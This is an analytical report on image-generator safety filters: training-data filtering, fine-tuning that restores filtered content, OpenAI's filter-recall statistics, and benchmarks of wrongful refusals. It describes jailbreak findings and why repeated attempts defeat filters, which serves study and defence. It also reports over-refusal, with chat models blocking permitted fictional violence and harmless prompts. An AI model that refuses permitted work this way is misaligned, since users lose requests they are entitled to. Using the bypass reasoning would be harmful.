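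The checker could therefore help people who wanted filtering, such as a teacher who didn't want nudity to appear by accident in front of a class, but it could not stop someone who set out to make a prohibited image.

Some users who wanted the safety checker had trouble getting it to work. In the fast.ai forum discussion *Stable Diffusion v2*, a user whose Twitter bot posted generated pictures found that the checker was apparently switched off in version 2.0, with no instructions for adding it back. In the Hugging Face forum discussion *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, another user kept getting an empty result from the checker and eventually traced the problem to the installed version of Diffusers. Two forum posts aren't enough to tell how common such problems were.

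### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

A filter on the training data is harder to remove because it affects what the model learns. Stability AI announced in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* (November 2022) that it had removed adult content from the training data with LAION's classifier. The classifier scores how likely each image is to be unsafe, and the developer discards images that score above a chosen threshold.

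Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained the choice in messages quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, arguing that an open model must not contain both children and sexual content, so one of them had to be removed. A model can combine the two even if it learned them separately. OpenAI could leave some sexual imagery in DALL·E 3's training data and rely on later filters to catch the results, but Stability AI could not count on any later filter running.

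Many users objected. Some called the change censorship, and one complained, in a comment quoted by Creative Bloq, that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". Users also found that they could no longer imitate certain artists or depict celebrities as easily. Mostaque attributed this to version 2.0's new text encoder, which replaced OpenAI's CLIP encoder and was trained on LAION's data, which contained fewer artists and celebrities. Fortune (2022) also reported that Stability AI had not filtered the artists out.

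The complaint about pictures of people was better founded. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Landscapes and architecture had improved, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Version 2.1, released weeks after 2.0, used a looser filter that the company expected to produce fewer false positives.

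Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists a threshold of 0.1 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for the extra training that produced 2.1. Stability AI's own card for 2.0, also on Hugging Face, gives the same 0.1. (The 2.1 card's general description of the training data still mentions only 0.1, which is easy to misread as the setting for both versions.) The scores in this table are invented to show the difference:

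| Image's score | Version 2.0, threshold 0.1 | Version 2.1, threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Kept | Kept |
| 0.20 | Removed | Kept |
| 0.90 | Removed | Kept |
| 0.99 | Removed | Removed |

If the scores were accurate probabilities, 80 of every 100 images that scored 0.20 would be harmless, and the 2.0 filter would have removed all 100. The 2.1 filter would have kept them, but it would also have kept images that scored 0.90, and 90 of every 100 of those would be unsafe. Stability AI went from a very strict setting to a very loose one, and its announcement did not say how many images either setting removed.

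The looser threshold applied to only about 14% of the smaller 2.1 model's training steps (220,000, compared with 1.4 million at the strict threshold) and about 8% of the larger model's. Stability AI still reported better anatomy and hands, so the model seems to have recovered some of what it had missed quite quickly.

One weakness of filtering an open-weight model's training data is that any user with the skill and the pictures can train the removed content back in, whereas the vendor of a hosted model decides what to add later. OpenAI had filtered DALL·E 2's training data strictly because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. Mostaque made the same point about Stable Diffusion, comparing the model to a pizza base that users could top as they liked, and told critics that they could train sexual content back in.

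### The dispute over bodies in Stable Diffusion 3

The dispute over filtering training data resumed when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* describes how users quickly filled Reddit with the model's images of mangled hands and upside-down bodies. Many blamed the removal of adult images from the training data, including Justin Maier, chief executive of the model-sharing site Civitai, who had made a similar complaint about SDXL, Stability AI's 2023 model.

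Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data, according to its research paper on the model, but that doesn't establish that the filter caused the problem. 404 Media's reporter could not confirm the explanation, and Techzine noted that SDXL Turbo, an earlier Stability AI model, did not have the same problem.

In its July 2024 *License Update*, Stability AI admitted to quality problems, mainly with body poses and with words that had appeared too rarely in the training set. This fits the users' explanation, since a filter for explicit images could also remove unusual poses, but the dataset may have had few such poses to begin with. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training the same model with and without the filter and comparing the bodies it draws.

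### What happens when only the data changes

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran an experiment of this kind on a different model, although they did not test anatomy specifically. They trained one text-to-image design several times with identical settings and changed only the training data. Each version then produced 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from hostile prompts and 1,000 from harmless ones, and automated classifiers judged the results. These are the four versions trained on about 8 million images:

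| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe pictures from hostile prompts | Unsafe pictures from harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

In the original training data, 1.2% of images were labelled unsafe. Removing them all reduced violating output from hostile prompts by about a fifth, so most of it remained. With harmless prompts, the training data made no clear difference, and the researchers attribute the roughly 1% of output still flagged as violating to classifier error.

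The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 1 million instead of 8 million, the unsafe share of all output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Doubling a dataset without filtering the new half could therefore make a model worse if that half has a higher share of unsafe images than the old one, even though it also adds harmless images.

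The model still produced some unsafe images after the researchers removed every training image labelled unsafe. They attribute much of this to the text encoder, which had already been trained on separate web data. Replacing the CLIP encoder with SafeCLIP, a version altered to weaken unsafe associations, cut the unsafe share of output from 14.7% to 9.6% when the training data contained no images labelled unsafe. A change of encoder also contributed to Stable Diffusion 2.0's trouble drawing celebrities. The "0%" dataset may also have contained unsafe images that the labelling model missed.

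Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of quality on three standard measures after filtering, which is some evidence that removing sexual images doesn't have to ruin a model's ability to draw anatomy. But those measures average over many everyday scenes and could miss a problem with particular poses. The filter also removed only 1.2% of the images, and the strict filter Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion 2.0 may have removed far more.

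The researchers also compared open-weight models released between 2022 and 2026, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. Despite four years of work on filters, newer models generally produced unsafe pictures at higher rates on this test. Part of the increase may come from newer models following all instructions more closely, including harmful ones.

### Licences and fine-tuned variants

Since developers cannot make users run a filter, they also rely on licences. Stability AI's (2024) Community License, last updated in July 2024, allows free commercial use by businesses with annual revenue of up to $1 million and requires users to obey the law and the company's acceptable-use policy. The European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* entry lists the same licence for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in October 2024. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [dev] licence goes further and requires filters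 or manual review. Either company can act against a business that breaks its terms, but a licence is of little use against an anonymous person working offline.

Users rarely have to accept a model as the developer released it. With fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of pictures. A common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables of numbers:

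W′ = W + BA

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1 million weights. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, the addition has only 16,000 numbers to train and store. The resulting files are small enough to share easily, and most of them have innocent uses, such as imitating a drawing style. The same method can restore content that the developer filtered out.

Civitai became a centre for these variants. In 2024 it allowed pornography but banned sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented. 404 Media reported that the site nonetheless made it very easy to download and combine models to produce non-consensual sexual images. Civitai's rules on posting did not control what users made after downloading the models.

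In June 2024, Civitai banned all Stable Diffusion 3 models and any models trained on their output. It did so because it feared that the new licence gave Stability AI too much power over its users' work, not to prevent harmful pictures. Stability AI revised the licence the following month. The ban shows that a sharing site can quickly block an entire family of models when it sees a threat to its business.

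An older open-weight model is hard to withdraw. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the dataset used for early versions of Stable Diffusion, contained images of child sexual abuse. The researchers called on legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of the model for download (Fortune, 2023). That would make it harder for new users to find but would not remove the copies people already had. Google had avoided this problem with its first Imagen model, which it built using a LAION dataset, by deciding not to release it after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data.

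### The tools behind AI-made abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse imagery online, has some of the best evidence on how offenders use these models. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

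These counts depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* page. The rise in videos is probably too large for this alone to explain, and it came as open-source video models became much more widely available. The counts also leave out material that offenders make and keep offline, so the true total is certainly higher.

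The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source models as offenders' "tool of choice" because they run locally without moderation. Fine-tuning has made the problem worse. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, including some that imitated known abuse victims or child actors. Offenders can thus use a victim's pictures to make new ones long after the abuse has ended.

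Analysts also saw offenders advise one another against hosted systems such as Grok Imagine, and some forums banned members who tried to use them. The offenders feared the companies would keep records that could identify them. This suggests that account monitoring deters at least some people, which no filter on a downloaded model can do. But the finding concerns particular dark-web communities that care a great deal about anonymity. People who are less careful, or who don't think they are breaking the law, may still abuse hosted systems.

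Lawmakers have begun to target the custom models themselves. When the Internet Watch Foundation published its report in March 2026, the UK Parliament was close to passing a bill that would criminalize making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material. The EU was negotiating similar rules. The United States had no federal law explicitly banning such generators, although prosecutors could bring charges over the images people made with them.

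## How hosted filters performed in hostile tests

The vendor of a hosted system can test all its filters together before release. OpenAI published results from such tests for GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025 and for two successors in 2026. Google DeepMind gives no comparable figures for its recent Gemini image models, so most of the public numbers come from OpenAI testing its own product.

### GPT-4o and the cost of extra refusals

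OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safeguards with three sets of prompts. The first came from vetted outside testers, including some from the data company Scale AI, who tried to get around the safeguards by any method they liked. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. For the second set, OpenAI generated thousands more conversations from its written policies, some with uploaded images. The third set consisted of text prompts meant to reflect real use.

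For each set, OpenAI reported how often the system produced nothing that broke the policy and how often it accepted requests that the policy allows. OpenAI measured both rates with the prompt and output filters alone, then again with the chat model also able to refuse.

| Prompts | Safe outcomes, filters only | Safe outcomes, with chat refusals | Allowed requests accepted, filters only | Allowed requests accepted, with chat refusals |
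|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Generated conversations | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Real-world prompts | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' prompts, chat refusals cut unsafe outcomes from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. If the test had contained equal numbers of allowed and forbidden requests, that would be about five extra wrongful refusals for each unsafe outcome prevented. The equivalent figure for the generated conversations is more than eleven. These ratios are only a rough guide because OpenAI did not publish the actual mix of requests.

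Chat refusals blocked the largest share of allowed requests in the category of violent, abusive or hateful pictures. On 1,266 examples from the human testers, adding chat refusals reduced unsafe outcomes from 8.6% to 4.8%, but also reduced acceptance of allowed requests from 91.7% to 79.5%. OpenAI's policy permitted a lot of fictional violence, and the chat model had to accept or refuse each request before the picture existed, so it couldn't check how graphic the picture would be.

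For erotic content, both measures changed less. Unsafe outcomes fell from 2.9% to 2.1%, and acceptance of allowed requests fell from 91.2% to 88.4%. With 364 examples, the 0.8-point drop in unsafe outcomes is about three cases. The human testers' set for illicit instructions had 25 examples, too few to support any conclusion. OpenAI reported a 99.9% safe score on that set. Since 25 yes-or-no results cannot produce that figure, OpenAI presumably averaged repeated runs or judgements.

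Whether the extra refusals were worthwhile depends on what they prevented. Refusing five harmless battle scenes might be justified if it stops one sexual picture of a real person, but not if it stops only one gory fantasy painting. OpenAI's scores count every violation equally, so they don't show whether the extra refusals were justified overall, but they do suggest that the chat model was too quick to refuse prompts involving violence.

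### Why the real-world prompts scored differently

On the real-world prompts, the complete system wrongly refused 0.7% of allowed requests, about a twentieth of the rate on the outside testers' prompts. This is probably because people trying to break a filter write requests close to the limits of the policy, so even their allowed requests look suspicious. Some ordinary requests might look suspicious too, such as a novelist's request for a picture of a murder scene.

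The same set also had the highest share of unsafe outcomes, 6.8%, which is harder to explain because one would expect real users' prompts to be easier to handle than deliberate attacks. OpenAI described the set as representative of production but also said that it drew examples from across its safety categories, so the set may contain many more risky requests than ordinary traffic. The 6.8% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of all ChatGPT pictures that broke the rules in 2025.

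Chat refusals made almost no difference on these prompts. Per 1,000 cases, they prevented about three unsafe outcomes and added about three wrongful refusals. A test with only hostile prompts would have greatly exaggerated both effects.

### ChatGPT Images 2.0: two filters, one set of pictures

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test that measured the prompt filter and the output filter separately. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from hostile prompts. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and, by consensus, found 685 (22.0%) in violation. OpenAI then counted how many of the 685 each filter would have caught.

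The output filter caught 598 (87.3%) and the prompt filter 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658 (96.1%). The published counts are enough to work out how the two filters overlapped:

| | Output filter caught it | Output filter missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter caught it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt filter missed it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The 27 images that both filters missed would have reached the user. If the two filters' mistakes were independent, meaning that a miss by one made a miss by the other no more likely, the expected share of joint misses would be the product of the two miss rates:

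12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%

If the two filters failed independently, about 20 of the 685 images would have passed both, but 27 (3.9%) did, so the filters seem to share some weaknesses. The prompt filter caught 78% of the images that the output filter also caught, but only 69% of those that the output filter missed. The excess over the expected number is only seven images, though, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty if the filters were independent.

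The filters could easily have overlapped more, because the reasoning monitor checks both the request and the finished picture. OpenAI does not say whether the prompt filter's score includes the monitor's check of the request. Either way, adding the prompt filter reduced the misses from 87 to 27, which is most of the reduction a fully independent filter would have achieved.

### Thinking mode: fewer bad pictures, harder to catch

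OpenAI ran the same prompts in thinking mode, which plans an image before drawing it. The first run produced too few violating images, so OpenAI repeated the prompts, generating 6,944 images in total.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the output filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
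| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Expected misses if independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Actual misses | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Violating images shown, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In thinking mode, the filters' mistakes were very close to independent. Independence predicts about 56 missed images, and the filters missed 58.

Both modes would have shown users a violating image on a little under 0.9% of attempts. The filters missed 12.5% of violating images in thinking mode, compared with 3.9% in standard mode, but thinking mode made violating images less than a third as often. Comparing recall alone would therefore make thinking mode look much less safe than standard mode.

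Recall probably fell because thinking mode left the filters with subtler requests to catch. Thinking mode is trained to turn hostile requests into safe pictures, and this training should work best on openly hostile requests, which a prompt filter also catches most easily. If thinking mode handles those itself, the violating images that remain come from subtler requests, and the same filter will catch a smaller share of them. The prompt filter's recall fell by about 29 points and the output filter's by about 10, as one would expect if most of the remaining requests had harmless-looking wording.

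All these results depend on the grader. It labelled 2,427 of the standard-mode pictures acceptable. If 1% of those labels were wrong and the filters also missed those pictures, another 24 violating images would have reached users, almost doubling the 27 that OpenAI counted. Taking ten judgements per picture reduces random errors but doesn't help much if the grader consistently misapplies part of the policy. OpenAI doesn't report how often the grader agreed with human reviewers.

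### ChatGPT Images 2.5: a small improvement that could be chance

In September 2026, OpenAI tested two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, on hostile prompts and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison. Each prompt could end in a safe picture, a block, or a violating picture shown to the user.

| | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
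| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0, tested again | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Sunburst showed a third fewer violating pictures than Images 2.0, but neither that difference nor the one between Flare and Images 2.0 was statistically significant, overall or in any policy category.

OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits two systems that receive the same prompts. The test counts only the prompts on which one system failed and the other didn't. If the systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed on any of these prompts.

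Sunburst's improvement on sexual content may rest on only a few pictures. Images 2.0 showed a violating picture for 2.07% of these prompts and Sunburst for 0.52%, a drop of three quarters. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts, but the percentages fit a set of 193, with four failures for Images 2.0 and one for Sunburst. If Images 2.0 also failed on the prompt that Sunburst failed, the systems differ on three prompts, all in Sunburst's favour. Two equally reliable systems would produce a split this one-sided, in either direction, with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so the result is weak evidence of improvement. For extremism, the fall from 2.56% to zero fits a single violating picture in a set of 39 prompts.

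The other two outcomes in the overall results did change significantly, with both 2.5 models producing safe pictures more often than Images 2.0 and needing fewer blocks. OpenAI's evidence therefore better supports the claim that its generator has become less likely to draw something prohibited than the claim that fewer prohibited pictures get through.

How much the filters had to block varied greatly by category. Sunburst generated a safe image 90.4% of the time on political prompts but only 10.4% of the time on sexual prompts, where the filters blocked nearly all the rest. A fault in the filters would therefore matter much more for sexual images than for political ones, at least if users' requests resembled those in the test.

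Sunburst's highest failure rate, 2.86%, was on prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. If every block in that category stopped a picture that would have broken the policy, the filters caught about 78% of violating images there (10.2 of every 13.1), compared with more than 99% for sexual content. Images 2.0 did slightly better on wrongdoing, at 2.45%, though OpenAI says the difference isn't significant.

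### Biological instructions

In a separate test, OpenAI asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and had a bioweapons expert review the results. The expert judged a limited number of them accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI then wrote a policy for such images and tested its reasoning monitor on 772 of them.

It reported only that the monitor's recall and precision (the share of blocks that were correct) were comparable to those of its text filters, without giving figures for either. This is a serious gap for a category in which a single missed image could matter a great deal.

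For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests it already used for language models. It told the image models to write their reasoning and a final answer inside a picture, then graded the answer. Neither version reached the company's threshold for high capability in biology or hacking, but OpenAI applied the stricter biological filters anyway. It again described the monitor's performance as comparable to that of its text filters, without giving numbers.

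### Why results from different releases don't compare

In April, OpenAI measured an unsafe rate of 0.87% for Images 2.0 in standard mode. When it tested Images 2.0 again in September as a baseline, the rate was 1.64%. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, but the prompts, the grader or the filters may have changed.

In the September test, Sunburst had a lower rate than the older system on the same prompts, though chance could account for the difference. Only this comparison is evidence about which system is safer. Sunburst's 1.09% in September was higher than the older system's 0.87% in April, but that does not show that Sunburst is less safe.

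The 2025 results are even harder to compare. The complete GPT-4o system had an unsafe rate of 2.9% on the outside testers' conversations, but OpenAI used different prompts and a different scoring method. By April 2026, OpenAI had also switched from checking pictures against a list of policy categories to judging the risk of actual harm. The drop from 2.9% to about 1% might reflect better filters, easier prompts or a narrower definition of harm.

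The 2026 cards omit the over-blocking rate, which matters here too because a system that refused every request would have an unsafe rate of 0%. In the GPT-4o results, a gain of 1.6 percentage points in safety came with a loss of 8.5 points in correct acceptance. The published figures for Images 2.5 don't show whether it is better or worse than GPT-4o at allowing legitimate requests.

OpenAI could easily track whether wrongful refusals were rising or falling by running each new system on the set of allowed requests it already had from outside testers in 2025. It would be less useful to check how often the filters would block the 2,427 acceptable pictures from the April test, because a hostile request may deserve a refusal even when the resulting picture is harmless.

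### What happens when someone keeps trying

A failure rate of about 1% per attempt sounds low, but a user can try more than once. If each attempt has probability p of producing a violating picture, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one such picture in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, so (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail. At Sunburst's overall success rate of 1.09%, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9891⁶⁴ = 0.504.

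| Attempts | At 1.09% each (all hostile prompts) | At 0.52% each (sexual prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 64 | 50% | 28% |
| 200 | 89% | 65% |

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the 1.09% is an average over many prompts, and some prompts are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose 2.18% of prompts produce a violating picture half the time and the rest never do. The average is still 1.09%, but someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 64 times has only about a 2% chance of success.

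The Wukong study ran each prompt ten times, and an average of 54% of runs produced an unsafe picture. If every run had independently had that chance, more than 99.9% of the prompts would have produced at least one unsafe picture. Only about 90% did, so some prompts must have been much less likely than average to produce one.

The formula can also underestimate the risk. A person who learns from each refusal and changes the request may do better on the sixtieth attempt than on the first. Account monitoring makes this harder, because dozens of blocked requests form a much clearer pattern than one. OpenAI suspends some accounts for continued misuse, but its hostile tests score requests individually and don't measure how soon a suspension would come.

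If different people made 10,000 hostile attempts with prompts like those in OpenAI's test, a rate of 1.09% would produce about 109 violating pictures on average, whether or not the attempts' outcomes were independent. For a vendor with many millions of users, this total may matter more than any one user's chance of getting a violating picture.

The need for repeated attempts also makes it hard for outsiders to check a reported weakness. In July 2026, the security company Mindgard reported that a simple prompt could make SpaceXAI's Grok produce sexual and violent images. Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it, but Mindgard maintained that further attempts could eventually succeed (Axios, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because if a prompt works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, ten refusals in a row will still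 happen about 35% of the time.

### Attacks by outside researchers

From 2023 to October 2026, researchers kept finding ways past the filters on successive generations of image models. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), who proposed a new defence in *SafeGuider*, found that hostile prompts got past commercial moderation services between about 2% and 99% of the time, depending on the test. That range covers the moderation services alone, and a hosted system with an output filter might still have caught many of the pictures. But complete systems also failed. Mindgard got sexualised and violent pictures from ChatGPT before it reported the problem with Grok, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. In October 2026, researchers got recent OpenAI and Google models to produce nude images with some consistency, according to gen-ai.news'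 *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, wrote that newer models were reportedly even more susceptible. Determined people can still get through, but these findings don't contradict OpenAI's low failure rates. Those rates are averages over a fixed set of prompts, while an attacker can keep using whichever prompt works.

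## Outside benchmarks of wrongful refusals and missed harms

OpenAI and Google leave over-blocking out of their 2026 documents, but outside researchers can measure it by sending a system harmless requests and counting how many it refuses. The refusal rate varies widely with the requests they choose. In tests from 2025 and 2026, it ranged from zero to about nine in ten.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

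Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used AI to write the prompts in *OVERT*, including 4,600 harmless ones that a crude filter might refuse and 1,785 harmful ones for comparison. One harmless prompt describes a stage production of Macbeth with a bloody dagger. Another asks for James Bond's driving record, which sounds like a request for private information about a real person.

For seven of the nine categories, the researchers started with harmless questions that language models tend to refuse and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into requests for pictures. The existing questions about violence and discrimination were too mild or too odd, so Gemini wrote new prompts for those two categories. It then removed any prompt it judged harmful. Because Gemini was judging its own prompts, two of the researchers checked 100 per category. They agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" labels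 in every category.

Some of the remaining prompts were too innocent to trigger any filter, so the researchers gave each prompt to another model, Chameleon-7B, eight times and kept only those it refused often enough. One refusal in eight was enough for a privacy prompt, while a prompt about illegal activities needed eight out of eight. A system's refusal rates in different categories are not comparable, because prompts in some categories had to be much more provocative to be included.

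For the harmful set, Gemini changed harmless prompts as little as possible to make them harmful. The researchers checked 200 of the results and judged 4.5% still harmless.

They then sent harmless prompts to five systems, counting DALL·E 3 twice because its filters behaved differently in ChatGPT and in the API, the interface for developers' programs. Each system got 200 prompts per category, except the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3, which got 100. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each system refused.

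| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, API | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual privacy | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Public information | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
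| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe actions | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |

On individual privacy, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT hardly distinguished harmless prompts from harmful ones, refusing 88.0% of the harmless prompts and 93.0% of their harmful versions. Through the API, it distinguished them fairly well, refusing 7.5% and 55.0%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI ran the same filters in both but set them more strictly for the general public. Refusals by the chat model may also have contributed.

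FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3.0% of those about copyright. The researchers had set the model's tolerance for risky content to the lowest level, so a looser setting would probably have led to fewer refusals.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused only 3.0% of the harmful prompts, so its near-zero rate of wrongful refusals does not show good judgement. Its only filter was an external safety checker that looks mainly for sexual content. Even on the harmful sexual prompts, the checker blocked only 16.5% of the pictures, and about 60% of the prompts produced a harmful picture that the user would have seen, so it caught at best about one in five of the harmful pictures.

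In the illegal-activities category, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones (74.0% vs. 67.0%), as did FLUX1.1 Pro (72.5% vs. 58.4%). Cheng and colleagues see this as a possible critical flaw in the filters, but their prompt selection could explain part of it. Chameleon had already refused every harmless prompt in this category eight times in a row, while the harmful versions did not have to meet that requirement.

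OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs have all released newer generators since, so these figures describe the filters of early 2025.

### Does more safety mean more over-blocking?

Cheng and colleagues found that systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The Spearman rank correlation between safety and wrongful refusals was 0.898, where 1 means that both measures rank the systems in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The researchers describe this as evidence of a fundamental trade-off.

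The figure seems to come from data in which each system appears several times, once for each broad group of categories. The overall averages give a weaker relationship:

| System | Harmless prompts refused (rank) | Harmful prompts handled safely (rank) | Difference in rank, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% (1) | 19.5% (1) | 0 |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% (2) | 67.4% (4) | −2 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% (3) | 57.5% (2) | 1 |
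| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% (4) | 62.2% (3) | 1 |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% (5) | 82.5% (5) | 0 |

With n systems, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7

Without Stable Diffusion 3.5, which barely filters at all, it falls to 0.4. Neither number means much with so few systems.

Part of the correlation also comes from the scoring method. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three AI judges found the picture harmless. A system that refused 80% of all prompts at random would therefore look both very safe and very over-cautious, even though it could not recognise harm.

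DALL·E 3's API refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and was also safer on the harmful ones, so there is no fixed trade-off between safety and wrongful refusals across systems. Within one vendor's products, however, the stricter system did refuse more harmless prompts. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT handled 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts safely than the API did, but it also refused 33 points more of the harmless ones.

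Later work also suggests that filters could improve. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a detector that wrongly blocked 5.27% of OVERT's harmless prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the lowest rate of the seven methods compared. The detector had adapted to 200 other prompts from the same benchmark, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones. It also made more mistakes on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

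The safety scores are less reliable than the refusal rates. When the AI judges saw only the picture and not the prompt, Imagen 3's share of results rated safe on harmful prompts rose from 57.5% to 83.7%, and Stable Diffusion 3.5's rose from 19.5% to 70.7%. A drawing of people around a table of blueprints looks harmless unless the judge knows that the user asked for a picture of people planning a crime, and whether it counts as a missed harm depends partly on policy.

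A health study from the same period used much plainer requests. In May 2025, Chu, Modi and colleagues asked ten image generators for pictures that contradict public health advice, such as ones presenting vaping as healthy or tanning beds as safe (*Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards*, 2026). They submitted 50 prompts twice to each generator, and two reviewers judged the results. They also submitted control versions without the harmful element.

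| Generator | Potentially harmful pictures, out of 100 requests | Control requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 0 | 100% |
| Adobe Firefly | 9 | 100% |
| Meta AI | 21 | 100% |
| Flux | 52 | 97% |
| Recraft | 53 | 84% |
| Gemini | 64 | 100% |
| Midjourney | 65 | 100% |
| Ideogram | 70 | 100% |
| Stability AI | 89 | 100% |
| Reve | 98 | 100% |

Recraft did badly on both measures, and ChatGPT did perfectly on both. But the controls were very easy, and one just asked for an image of a person. The study didn't include borderline requests, such as an anti-smoking poster with a teenager holding a cigarette, where ChatGPT's strictness would probably cause wrongful refusals. The reviewers also judged the pictures against public health guidance, not each company's policy, so the vendors' policies may have allowed some of the 521 harmful pictures.

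### Why rewriting the prompt was a poor cure

Vendors already used prompt rewriting to make risky requests safer, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether it could also keep harmless requests from being refused. They instructed Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite the harmless prompts in two categories while keeping their meaning, and people then checked whether each rewrite did so.

| | Sexual content | Illegal activities |
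|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts that kept their meaning | 66.2% | 44.0% |
| Refused by Imagen 3, before and after | 68.0% → 50.5% | 48.0% → 2.0% |
| Refused by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, before and after | 36.5% → 7.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% |
| Refused by FLUX1.1 Pro, before and after | 62.0% → 41.9% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

Gemini sometimes added a reassuring context, such as education, which usually preserved the meaning. At other times it replaced the sensitive word with something vague, which often changed the meaning.

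Refusal rates alone make prompt rewriting look much more effective than it was. For sexual content, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT accepted 63.5% of the original prompts and 93.0% of the rewritten ones, but only 66.2% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. If both figures cover the same prompts, between 59% and 66% of requests would have been accepted with their meaning intact, which is little if any gain. For illegal activities, that share would have risen substantially, from 26% to at least 41%, but rewriting would still have changed the meaning of more than half of the requests.

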